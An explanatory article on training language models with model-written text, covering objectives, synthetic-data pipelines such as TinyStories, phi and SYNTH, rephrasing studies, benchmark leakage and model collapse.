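# Synthetic data and self-training in language models: learning from model-written text, predicted user ratings and the risk of model collapse

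## What does it mean to train a language model on model-written text?

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next token is, given the start of a passage. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about 0.8 of an English word. The model writes by picking a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Developers train the model on a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. People used to write nearly all of that text, most of which came from the public web, but language models now write a growing share.

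*Synthetic data* is training text that a model wrote. In *self-training*, a model trains on its own outputs, usually after some selection or scoring. The quantities of synthetic data are already large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models, most of which trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. A model can write only what its parameters already allow, so training on model-written text is circular unless something outside the model being trained supplies new information.

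### The training objectives

Training starts with *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large and varied corpus. For a text of $T$ tokens, the quantity to make small is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. A token that the model thought certain adds nothing to the loss. One to which it gave a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the text, so a page from a model trains the student in exactly the way a page from a person does.

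The outcome is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages that shape its behaviour go by the name of *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts $x$ with good responses $y$ and train the model to imitate them:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the same loss, usually counted on the response alone.

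Reinforcement learning (RL) does without the ready-made response. The model writes its own, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model in this role is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, and the quantity to make large is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log w(y)\,\right]$$

Here $w(y)$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how much that change counts.

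The score $r(x,y)$ often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that developers have trained on people's judgements of responses. Anthropic, for example, writes in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. The other term, the *KL penalty*, penalises the policy for differing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of $2.3\beta$, so its reward must be higher by at least that much to justify the change. Developers include the penalty because a reward model's scores are imperfect, and least reliable on text unlike the text it trained on.

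The two post-training methods differ greatly in how much outside information they give the model. A written demonstration may contain thousands of tokens that the model would not have produced, while a pass-or-fail verdict on the model's own response provides at most one bit of information.

### One prompt through the loop

Nearly all the methods generate text, select or score it, train on the result, and perhaps repeat the process. A small part of the K2-Horizon corpus is a clear example because its selection step needs no human judge. The K2 Team wrote templates for writing tasks and gave each task one to five requirements that a program can check, drawn from 37 types. For example, a prompt might ask for a professional email about new opening hours that has exactly three paragraphs and includes the word "reception".

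GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then writes out its reasoning and an email. A short program counts the email's paragraphs and searches for the required word. If the email fails any requirement, the program discards it. Otherwise, the prompt, reasoning and email become one document, and the new model trains on it with the ordinary next-token loss. The K2 Team ended up with 8.6 million such documents, totaling 44 billion tokens. Most of those tokens are reasoning, with a median of 3,600 per document against 465 for the response, because requirements such as using a letter exactly 32 times take a lot of counting.

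Selection also changes the mix of examples the student is trained on, even though it leaves the text of each response unaltered. Prompts with a single requirement made up 41.5 per cent of those the team generated but accounted for about half of the responses that passed, presumably because one requirement is easier to meet than five. Removing duplicate prompts then cut the share of single-requirement prompts to 22 per cent.

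The other methods are small variations on this procedure. If the model in training writes the emails itself and developers keep the ones that pass, the method is *rejection sampling*, a common form of self-training. If the result of the check becomes a reward of one or zero, and the model writes new emails after each update, the method is reinforcement learning. If a model that predicts users' reactions replaces the paragraph counter, the reward becomes an estimate of approval. Developers can also omit the check, as the K2 Team did for most of their synthetic pre-training text. They reason that a document provides a long series of predictions to learn from, and a wrong sum at the end affects only a few of them.

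### Where the new information comes from

In the email example, the student gets outside help from a model that can already write what it is asked to and a program that can count. It is useful to consider such contributions separately because each stops helping at a different point.

A stronger *teacher* passes on knowledge and habits that the student lacks, along with its own mistakes. The teacher need not write the text. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged their abilities into one student by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes the responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the experts, which are the source of the new information.

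Training on model-written text does not require a stronger model if there is a *verifier*, a check on the answer from outside the model. A famous example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who had won. The outside contribution can be small. In the K2 Team's tutoring dialogues, GPT-OSS-120B plays both tutor and pupil on 3.6 million hard mathematics problems, and the tutor's only advantage is a reference answer, usually just the final result, which it must not reveal. The tutor accepts the pupil's first attempt in roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the dialogues and in the rest asks questions until the pupil reaches the answer. The team did not check how often these longer dialogues reflect a real mistake by the pupil rather than the tutor's failure to recognise a correct attempt. They report a firmer result for programming.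 When an adviser with access to the reference solution and hidden tests inserted hints into the solver's reasoning on tasks it had failed, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 54 to 73 per cent.

Users are another source of training data, and they can tell whether an answer was useful to them, which a model can't determine with certainty. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about Claude Opus 5, states that chats and coding sessions may enter training when a user reports feedback, such as through the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it. However, users may reward answers that don't serve them well, and a model trained on their reactions learns from those as well as from the helpful ones.

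The remaining case is training a model on its own text with no outside contribution. The next-token loss on a body of text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text, and for text sampled from the model itself they already match. With an unlimited sample, training would therefore change nothing on average. A limited sample leaves out some rare words and facts by chance, and training on it makes the model less likely to produce them. This is how *model collapse* begins, the degradation that can build up over generations of models trained on earlier models' output. Filtering the text changes the result because the model is then trained to match only the part of its distribution that passes the filter.

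Most large projects are not in this last position, even when no verifier or user is involved, because they start from documents that people wrote. The K2 Team retrieve web pages on a question and have a model write a plan or a legal memorandum that draws on them. They also add simple questions to the end of web documents, such as how often the letter "g" occurs, with answers that a program computes. As they point out, this spells out a computation that the reader would otherwise have to do, but adds no information to the document. A good deal of synthetic text is useful in the same way, because it makes explicit what human text leaves implicit, though producing it takes computing time.

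### Why developers do it

The plainest reason to train on model-written text is that it costs less than hiring people to write. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a study from the research group Epoch, estimates that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as the web archive Common Crawl holds, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), training and running a small generator took 26.7 per cent of the total cost for a model of 400 million parameters, and 19.2 per cent for one of 1.1 billion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, synthetic data has also reduced the labour needed for post-training, in which people write demonstrations and compare answers.

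Developers also want to control what the text contains. Web pages contain little explicit reasoning, few transcripts of a program using tools, and hardly any examples of someone declining to answer. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, adds that some site owners now try to stop their pages from being collected. Its remedy is SYNTH, a corpus that models wrote from 58,698 chosen Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. The developers could decide, for example, that a fifth of the question-and-answer items should end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model that reads only confident answers learns to give one every time.

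The stock of human text is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues start from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, at about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimate that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss, and that several passes over the same text can stand in for up to five times as much new text.

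With both adjustments, the latest estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, from June 2024, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The text would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text than is efficient for training, which many do because small models are cheaper to run. In 2022 the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They changed their minds mainly because carefully filtered web text turned out to be better than they had assumed.

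Much of the training data for the open models of 2026 is synthetic. A shortage of good text explains this better than a literal shortage of text, which cannot be the reason because these models train on far fewer than 300 trillion tokens. When the K2 Team sorted 6.75 trillion tokens of web documents into five quality tiers, the top two held 1.9 trillion. But model-written text is practically unlimited. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year.

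### Where model-written text enters training in 2026

Model-written text now enters at every stage of training. In pre-training, much of it is human text that a model has rephrased. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a mix for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rephrasing web documents, for instance as questions and answers or in the tone of a textbook. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean developer SKT used its own models and stronger open ones to write new data for A.X K2, and mixed instruction-style examples into the later part of pre-training.

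That last practice makes the stages harder to separate. The K2 Team add a *mid-training* phase of about 1.9 trillion tokens, in which transcripts of models carrying out tasks appear well before post-training. SYNTH goes furthest, as its models learn facts, reasoning and the format of a conversation in a single stage, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards.

In post-training, models write demonstrations and, increasingly, the tasks themselves. The K2 Team had two newer models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write both the tasks and the worked attempts for supervised fine-tuning, while its reinforcement learning relies on verifiers that score task outcomes. DeepSeek followed a standard recipe for its next release and focused on generating checkable tasks and practice environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to these. Developers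 of closed models disclose less. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of training text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and confirms that some of the synthetic text came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. It does not state how much synthetic text was used or at which stage.

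## What can small models learn from synthetic text?

In early 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. The reason may be that coherent English requires a larger model, or that the web contains so many facts, names and styles that a small model has no capacity left to learn the basics. To find out, Eldan and Li (2023) built TinyStories, a training set that keeps grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning and leaves out nearly everything else.

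### Stories for three-year-olds

Eldan and Li, at Microsoft Research, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short stories that use only words a three-year-old would probably know. The main difficulty was getting varied stories, because the models wrote very similar ones when given the same request repeatedly, even at a high temperature, which makes less likely words come up more often. The researchers therefore collected about 1,500 basic words and required each story to contain a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from the list. An even split among the three classes would give 125 million combinations. In most prompts, they also asked for random features such as dialogue or a plot twist. When they asked for a story with "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings down the roof.

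The models trained on these stories mostly had between 1 million and 35 million parameters, and each took at most 30 hours to train on a single GPU. Standard benchmarks were useless for judging them, since most call for answers of a single word or short phrase. Eldan and Li instead wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many of them breaking off in mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 wrote an assessment of each completion as if it were a pupil's work, then gave it marks out of ten. The average marks for a few of the models are below. Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model.

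| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 12 layers | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.02 |
| Width 256, 12 layers | 7.80 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

As the models get larger, grammar improves first. Consistency with a story's opening improves sharply between widths 64 and 128, while creativity stays well below GPT-4's level. The comparison with GPT-2 favours the small models because GPT-2 was trained on web pages and the test uses children's stories. GPT-4 also generated some of the training text, so the high marks it gives may partly reflect a resemblance to its own writing.

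The individual answers show more clearly what the smallest models lacked. The model with 1 million parameters failed every factual prompt. In one, a girl asks whether cows can fly, and the model had her mother say yes. The model with 2.5 million parameters correctly wrote that a tired child goes to bed, but it still wrote that cows can fly. At 28 million parameters, the model got the cows right but wrote that people in France speak English. A model with 33 million parameters and four layers got both right. It also solved a small puzzle in which a girl likes cats and dogs but her mother refuses her a dog. The model had the girl ask her father for a cat. Depth and width seemed to matter for different things. A wide model with a single layer got some facts right but failed every prompt that required keeping track of the story, for example by writing that a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder and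 rescues Lucy.

All this would mean little if the models were reciting their training data. Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories after roughly the first 40 per cent, had the models finish them, and measured how much of each new ending $T$ also occurs in the original ending $T'$:

$$R(T,T')=\frac{|G_2(T)\cap G_2(T')|}{|G_2(T)|}$$

Here $G_2(T)$ is the set of pairs of neighbouring words in $T$, so an exact copy scores 1. Most endings differed greatly from the originals. The researchers also compared each ending with every story in the training set. In the example they print, the closest story scores 0.29. Most of the four- and five-word sequences the models wrote do not appear in the training data.

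In another test, a model trained on stories with instructions attached, but none of the instructions combined a summary with a list of required words. The model could still more or less follow both at once. The printed example contains all the required words but omits an operation that the summary mentions. These tests rule out copying and simple swapping of names, but, as Eldan and Li acknowledge, the models may still be reusing a stock of plots with new details.

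The experiment shows that a few million parameters are enough for coherent English if the subject matter is narrow. It did not compare the synthetic text with children's stories written by people in an equally small vocabulary, so it does not establish that the text had to be synthetic. Nobody has millions of such human-written stories, which is a practical reason for having a model write them.

### Once upon a time

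The random words produced less variety than one might expect. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59 per cent of the stories in TinyStories contain "once upon a time" and 17 per cent contain "a little girl named". The required words changed what happened in a story but had little influence on how it began. The repetition also affected the parameters of a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, in which the strongest of about 10 million learned links between one token and the next ran from the start of a story to the word "once".

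Finke and colleagues replaced the three words in the prompt with a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, for example responsibility, secret societies, lyric and inner monologue. Half of the prompts also specify a point of grammar, and a third specify a type of author. Each prompt also requires the first word to be a certain part of speech and to start with a certain letter, so that stories differ from the first token onwards. GPT-4o-mini used these prompts to write about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. The most common four-word phrase in the English set, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5 per cent of the stories.

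The new stories are clearly more varied, but it is harder to tell whether they make better training data. A 35-million-parameter model trained on SimpleStories beat the best-known TinyStories model on originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality, as judged by a GPT model. But it also used a new tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens instead of 50,257. The same design scored 26.7 points lower on coherence, out of 100, with the old tokenizer. Finke and colleagues did not build a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the stories. They also point out that TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters when its token embeddings, the values that represent its vocabulary, are included.

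### How synthetic was phi?

Microsoft's phi series extended the approach from children's stories to code and general knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) gave the idea its slogan and introduced phi-1, a Python model with 1.3 billion parameters. phi-1 was trained on less synthetic text than the title suggests. About 6 billion of its roughly 7 billion training tokens were human-written code and discussions. GPT-4 rated a sample of this material for its value to programming students, and a simple classifier used the ratings to select from the rest. GPT-3.5 wrote less than 1 billion tokens of textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

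The exercises improved the model far more than their number would suggest. It solved 29 per cent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, before training on them and 50.6 per cent afterwards, which was more than some models ten times its size.

phi-1.5, from September 2023, comes much closer to the slogan. Li and colleagues kept the same size and added about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-style text on 20,000 topics, so that roughly four fifths of the 30 billion tokens were synthetic and the rest was the filtered code. The model solved 40 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by writing small programs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 37.6 per cent, below the 45.3 per cent of Meta's much larger Llama 2 7B.

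Later phi models went back to mixing synthetic text with other sources. *It's All Training* connects this with the narrow textbook format, which gave the early models too little variety in their text. In phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Abdin and colleagues described in December 2024, synthetic text made up 40 per cent of about 10 trillion training tokens. Code made up 20 per cent, rewritten web pages and filtered web pages 15 per cent each, and books, papers and similar sources the remaining 10. phi-4 scored 80.4 per cent on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and 56.1 per cent on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o, which had written much of phi-4's training text, scored 74.6 and 50.6.

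### Leaked questions and missing facts

Scores like these soon made people suspect that test questions had got into the training data. Synthetic text makes this hard to rule out, because the teacher model was trained on text from the web, where the benchmarks are available. When prompted for a school mathematics problem, it may reproduce a known one with new names and numbers, which a search for identical wording will not find.

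Gunasekar and colleagues tried to answer this objection for phi-1. They found four HumanEval problems that shared a run of 13 words with the exercises, and judged all four to be coincidences. They then removed exercises that resembled a test problem in meaning or program structure, which made up more than 40 per cent of the set, and trained again. The new model still beat StarCoder, an open code model more than ten times as large. They also had people who had not worked on the data write 50 unusual problems, and used GPT-4 to mark the solutions. phi-1 scored 52 per cent and StarCoder 51. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but phi-1's lead over StarCoder fell from ten points or more on HumanEval to one point on the new problems. The exercises probably resembled HumanEval in style without containing its questions.

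In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Several model families, including phi, did worse on these than on the originals, though the better phi models still solved most of the new problems. For phi-4, Microsoft improved its filters and also tested the model on the American mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after it had collected the training data, so the problems could not have leaked. phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on this test too, which is evidence that its mathematical skill was real.

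Phi-4 was weaker at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 3 per cent correctly, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of the gap arose because Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline when unsure, but size must explain much of the rest. *It's All Training* cites estimates that a model can store between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 56 million parameters can store about 14 megabytes. It can store a method for solving equations once and apply it to any number of problems, but it has to store each date of birth separately.

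### Models trained on nothing else

*It's All Training* describes four of the Pleias models, which trained only on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that other models wrote from about 80 million tokens of source articles. Monad has 56 million parameters and trained on 180 billion tokens, more than two passes over the corpus. The two Baguettotron models have 321 million and 594 million parameters and trained on about 200 billion and 158 billion tokens, respectively. The largest model has 13 billion parameters, uses about 1 billion of them for each token, and trained on only 50 billion tokens.

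In the most useful comparison, the team trained the same 594-million-parameter design separately on SYNTH, the English Wikipedia and educational PDF files from the web, with the same tokenizer and number of steps. Accuracy is in per cent, and the computing time for SYNTH includes a share of the time used to generate it.

| Training text | Multiple choice (22 tests) | Open questions (8 tests) | GPU-hours |
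|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 | 2,379 |
| Wikipedia, about 17 passes | 26.1 | 10.2 | 945 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 | 1,019 |

The SYNTH model's lead is large but should be discounted somewhat. Guessing gives about 25 per cent on most multiple-choice tests, so those results barely measure what the two web models learned. They were trained to answer questions in a post-training stage of only about 100 million tokens, while the SYNTH model trained on questions and answers throughout. Commercial small models get far more post-training. The team calls the comparison equal in computing power, but that is true only of the training runs. When generation is included, the SYNTH model took about two and a half times as long, even though the table divides the generation time among four models and leaves out the calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that started the process.

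The Pleias models used much less training text than finished models from other developers, but they are not more accurate. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion tokens. The Pleias models, trained on a small fraction of that, score 4.7 points lower on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points lower on open questions.

The smaller Baguettotron does less well on an outside test, Universal Computing Research's *Compact Language Model Index*, where it scores 29.6 on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. Google's Gemma 3 270M scores 38.9, and SmolLM2, with less than half of Baguettotron's parameters, scores 37.8. The old GPT-2 scores lower overall, at 27.9, but beats Baguettotron on the grammar test. The index measures the probability a model assigns to each answer, without a chat format or any room for reasoning. This suits Baguettotron poorly, because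 it was trained on little besides questions followed by reasoning. Pleias' model page, *Baguettotron*, warns that the model does significantly worse on most tasks when users switch the reasoning off. Still, a model trained on ordinary web text has the useful advantage of coping much better with an unfamiliar format.

The Pleias models perform best on facts from their source articles. The team asked each model about 500 subjects from those articles and had another model check every statement. On average, the articles supported 41.7 per cent of statements from the 594-million-parameter Baguettotron and 29.5 per cent of those from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which is six times as large but had no special training on these subjects.

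The team then tested the models on 600 Wikipedia subjects that the source articles didn't cover. The largest Pleias model declined to answer on 67 per cent of them, up from 20 per cent, and when it did answer, the accuracy of its checkable statements fell from 82 to 62 per cent. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters at a time, declined on 7 per cent, and its accuracy stayed at 81 per cent. Declining is the right behaviour when a model lacks the information, but *It's All Training* acknowledges that the source articles set a hard limit on the models' knowledge.

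Leakage is also a concern here, though a milder one. The team carefully searched all 78 million SYNTH items for the titles of the 600 outside subjects, but that search did not cover benchmark questions. The team also added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in interim evaluations. This is a reasonable way to build a corpus, but it means the benchmarks had some influence on the choice of material.

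### Who supplied the skill?

In all of these experiments, the synthetic text came from a model that could already do what the student was learning, so the results don't show that models can teach themselves. GPT-4 could tell a coherent story long before the TinyStories models could, and it still scores higher than they do in every column of the table of marks. Pleias used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 133 million tokens of examples, fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 12 billion parameters on them, and used those models to write the corpus. The experiments show that a strong teacher can pass on a skill in a compact form. Measuring how much such text helps when it is mixed with web data requires controlled comparisons of different mixtures.

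The generating models also had help that the student never gets. Pleias' *SYNTH* (2025), the announcement of the corpus, explains that they could see the encyclopedia article or the final number of a mathematics problem, and then wrote out the reasoning as though they had not been given the answer. Variety also came from outside the models. Eldan and Li got repetitive stories until they added random words, and the Pleias team found that a single large model produced a narrow range of questions even with rotating instructions. Random words add no knowledge of the world, but they make the teacher write about things it would otherwise leave out.

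A weaker teacher model lowers the limit on what a student model can learn from its text. This need not matter for simple material. In *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) used an open model with 8 billion parameters to write 3 million fables for $405. It matters more where the teacher is weak in the language. In *Multilingual TinyStories*, Halder and Mukherjee (2026) used the Indian model Sarvam-M to write children's stories in seven Indian languages, and a filter removed Latin letters from 41 per cent of the Punjabi stories. A Punjabi sample printed in the paper is full of empty brackets, apparently where English words had been. A student trained on such stories will learn to reproduce the brackets, and may pick up habits of the teacher that are much harder to see.

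phi-4 looks like an exception, since it overtook GPT-4o in mathematics and science. But Microsoft did not simply train it on whatever GPT-4o wrote. The developers started from passages in books, web pages and code, compared several answers to the same question and kept those on which most agreed, and ran programs to see whether they worked. A student can overtake its teacher when something removes the teacher's mistakes, and in phi-4's case part of that work fell to tests and to text that people had written.

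## How much synthetic text helps in pre-training?

Some of the small models described above learned from synthetic text alone, but developers of large models usually mix it with web text and must decide how much to add and of what kind. To study this choice, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Their results suggest that about 30 per cent synthetic text works best. Later studies, which used other web text and other tests, found best shares ranging from an eighth of the training text to all of it.

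### Rephrasing a page or writing a textbook

Kang and colleagues compared two ways of making synthetic text. In *rephrasing*, a model rewrites a web page as either a Wikipedia-style article or a list of questions and answers. In the *textbook* method, the model takes only keywords and themes from the page. It uses them to outline a ten-chapter book for schoolchildren, students, specialists or the general public, then writes each chapter from the outline alone. Chapters averaged about 450 tokens, and whole books about 5,000.

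One of their examples starts from an advertisement for an intercooler, a part that cools the air going into an engine, for Porsche 911s built between 1978 and 1989. The rephrased article removes two of the three mentions of the product's name and keeps the model years, the two finishes and the claim about cooling area, but adds that the part is "an ideal choice". The question-and-answer version is less reliable. It gives the cooling area of the stock unit as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". It also misreads "Bolts in stock location", which means that the part bolts on where the old one was, and has a question about where to install the bolts.

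The textbook example comes from a text about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training. The outline lists the team's two main training fields as Ed Smith Stadium and the Gulf Coast League, which is not a field. The model doesn't return to the source when it writes the chapters, so it cannot correct the mistake, and any fact missing from the outline has to come from its own parameters. A synthetic textbook therefore takes little more than its topic from the web page, whereas rephrased text takes most of its information from the page and mainly its style from the generator.

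### A thousand training runs

Kang and colleagues generated all the synthetic text for their main experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their natural text was English Common Crawl without a quality filter. For each of the three kinds of synthetic text (articles, questions and answers, textbooks), they trained models on mixtures with 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent synthetic text. The models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers measured the models' average loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text, including court opinions, film subtitles and medical papers.

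To compare the mixtures, they fitted a curve to the losses of the models with 1 billion parameters:

$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and each mixture has its own $B$, $\beta$ and $E$. The first term is the part of the loss that more text of the same kind would remove, and doubling $D$ divides it by $2^{\beta}$. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain after training on unlimited text. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the losses at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 per cent.

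A speed-up is the ratio of the tokens that two mixtures need to reach the same loss. Solving the formula for $D$ gives

$$S(L)=\frac{D_{\text{web}}(L)}{D_{\text{mix}}(L)},\qquad D(L)=\left(\frac{B}{L-E}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that both curves have a $\beta$ of 0.3 and the same $E$. A mixture that leaves half as much removable loss as web text then counts as ten times as fast, because $2^{1/0.3}$ is about 10. One that leaves 38 per cent less counts as five times as fast. If the mixture has a lower $E$, the speed-up grows without limit as $L$ approaches the lowest loss that web text can reach. A figure such as "5-10x" therefore holds only for a certain range of losses. It also covers only training tokens, not the compute needed to generate the synthetic text.

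### What the runs found and what the curves add

At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Two thirds rephrased text worked about as well, but rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Synthetic textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss, especially in short training runs. A mixture with 67 per cent textbooks also did worse than web text, while one with 33 per cent overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

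Models learn faster from a mixture of synthetic text and Common Crawl than from either alone, partly because each lacks something the test contains. Kang and colleagues counted tokens in each corpus and found that models had high losses on tokens that were common in the test but rare in their training text. Synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of tokens than Common Crawl. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Common Crawl matched the test's token frequencies most closely and the mixtures still did better.

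These findings come from actual runs, but several others depend on extending the curves:

- **More data.** The runs stopped at 200 billion tokens, and the curves continue to 8 trillion. The check at 200 billion included the mixtures with one third rephrased text. It could not include pure rephrased text or the two-thirds mixtures, because the team had only 100 billion tokens of each rephrased kind. A tenfold speed-up at the end of the measured range would mean that 20 billion tokens of the mixture matched 200 billion of web text. Any speed-up over trillions of web tokens is a projection.
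- **Larger models.** The curves for model size use runs on 50 billion tokens and continue from 3 billion to 400 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text and that pure rephrased text falls behind web text as models grow.
- **Unlimited data and size.** A joint fit gives the mixture with one third Wikipedia-style text the lowest final loss. It also puts pure textbook text ahead of web text in the end, although textbooks did clearly worse in the runs. That makes these estimates the least reliable.

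All the runs also cover a single round of training on synthetic text, which leaves open what happens over many generations.

### Rephrasing or filtering?

Unfiltered web text is a weak baseline. Rephrasing it removes menus, repetition and broken sentences, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning that a filter could do with less compute.

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced web rephrasing for pre-training in *Rephrasing the Web* and reported that it made training about three times faster than on C4, a web corpus with basic cleaning. Their model, trained on equal parts C4 and rephrased text, averaged 49.4 per cent on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.3 for one trained on all of C4. On tests of specialised knowledge it scored 45.5, about the same as TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on far more web text. Maini and colleagues conclude that rephrasing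 speeds up learning but cannot add knowledge. A possible exception is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which training on synthetic text alone raised the score by about ten points. They suspect that the rephrasing model corrected some misconceptions as it wrote.

Larger speed-ups also depend on the baseline dataset. In DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's mixture needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, which is a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 2.7-fold against a mixture containing NVIDIA's rephrased text. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, rephrased a high-quality selection of pages, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of rewriting from that of choosing better pages.

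NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) trained 8-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens each. Replacing low-quality pages with rephrased versions raised the average score over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, although the MMLU score fell by about a point. Replacing four of eight repetitions of high-quality pages with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. The choice of filter made a bigger difference. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two existing web corpora with different filters, averaged 53.2 and 57.0 without any synthetic text. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rephrased pages were still accurate, and they suggest that misinformation may explain why scores fell on some tests.

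Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face compared filters and prompts directly in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 tests. The rephrased versions in this table made up half of the training text, and high-quality FineWeb pages made up the other half.

| Training text | Average score |
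|---|---|
| Low-quality FineWeb pages | 8.8 |
| High-quality FineWeb pages | 11.8 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |
| Rephrased in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Rephrased as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Rephrased as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Rephrased as mathematics problems with solutions | 15.3 |

Training on pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia worked better than training on the original pages, but slightly worse than training on pages selected by DCLM's filter. Only rewriting pages as exercises or other structured formats clearly beat DCLM. Some of that improvement may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test with questions and answers, by 18.7 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

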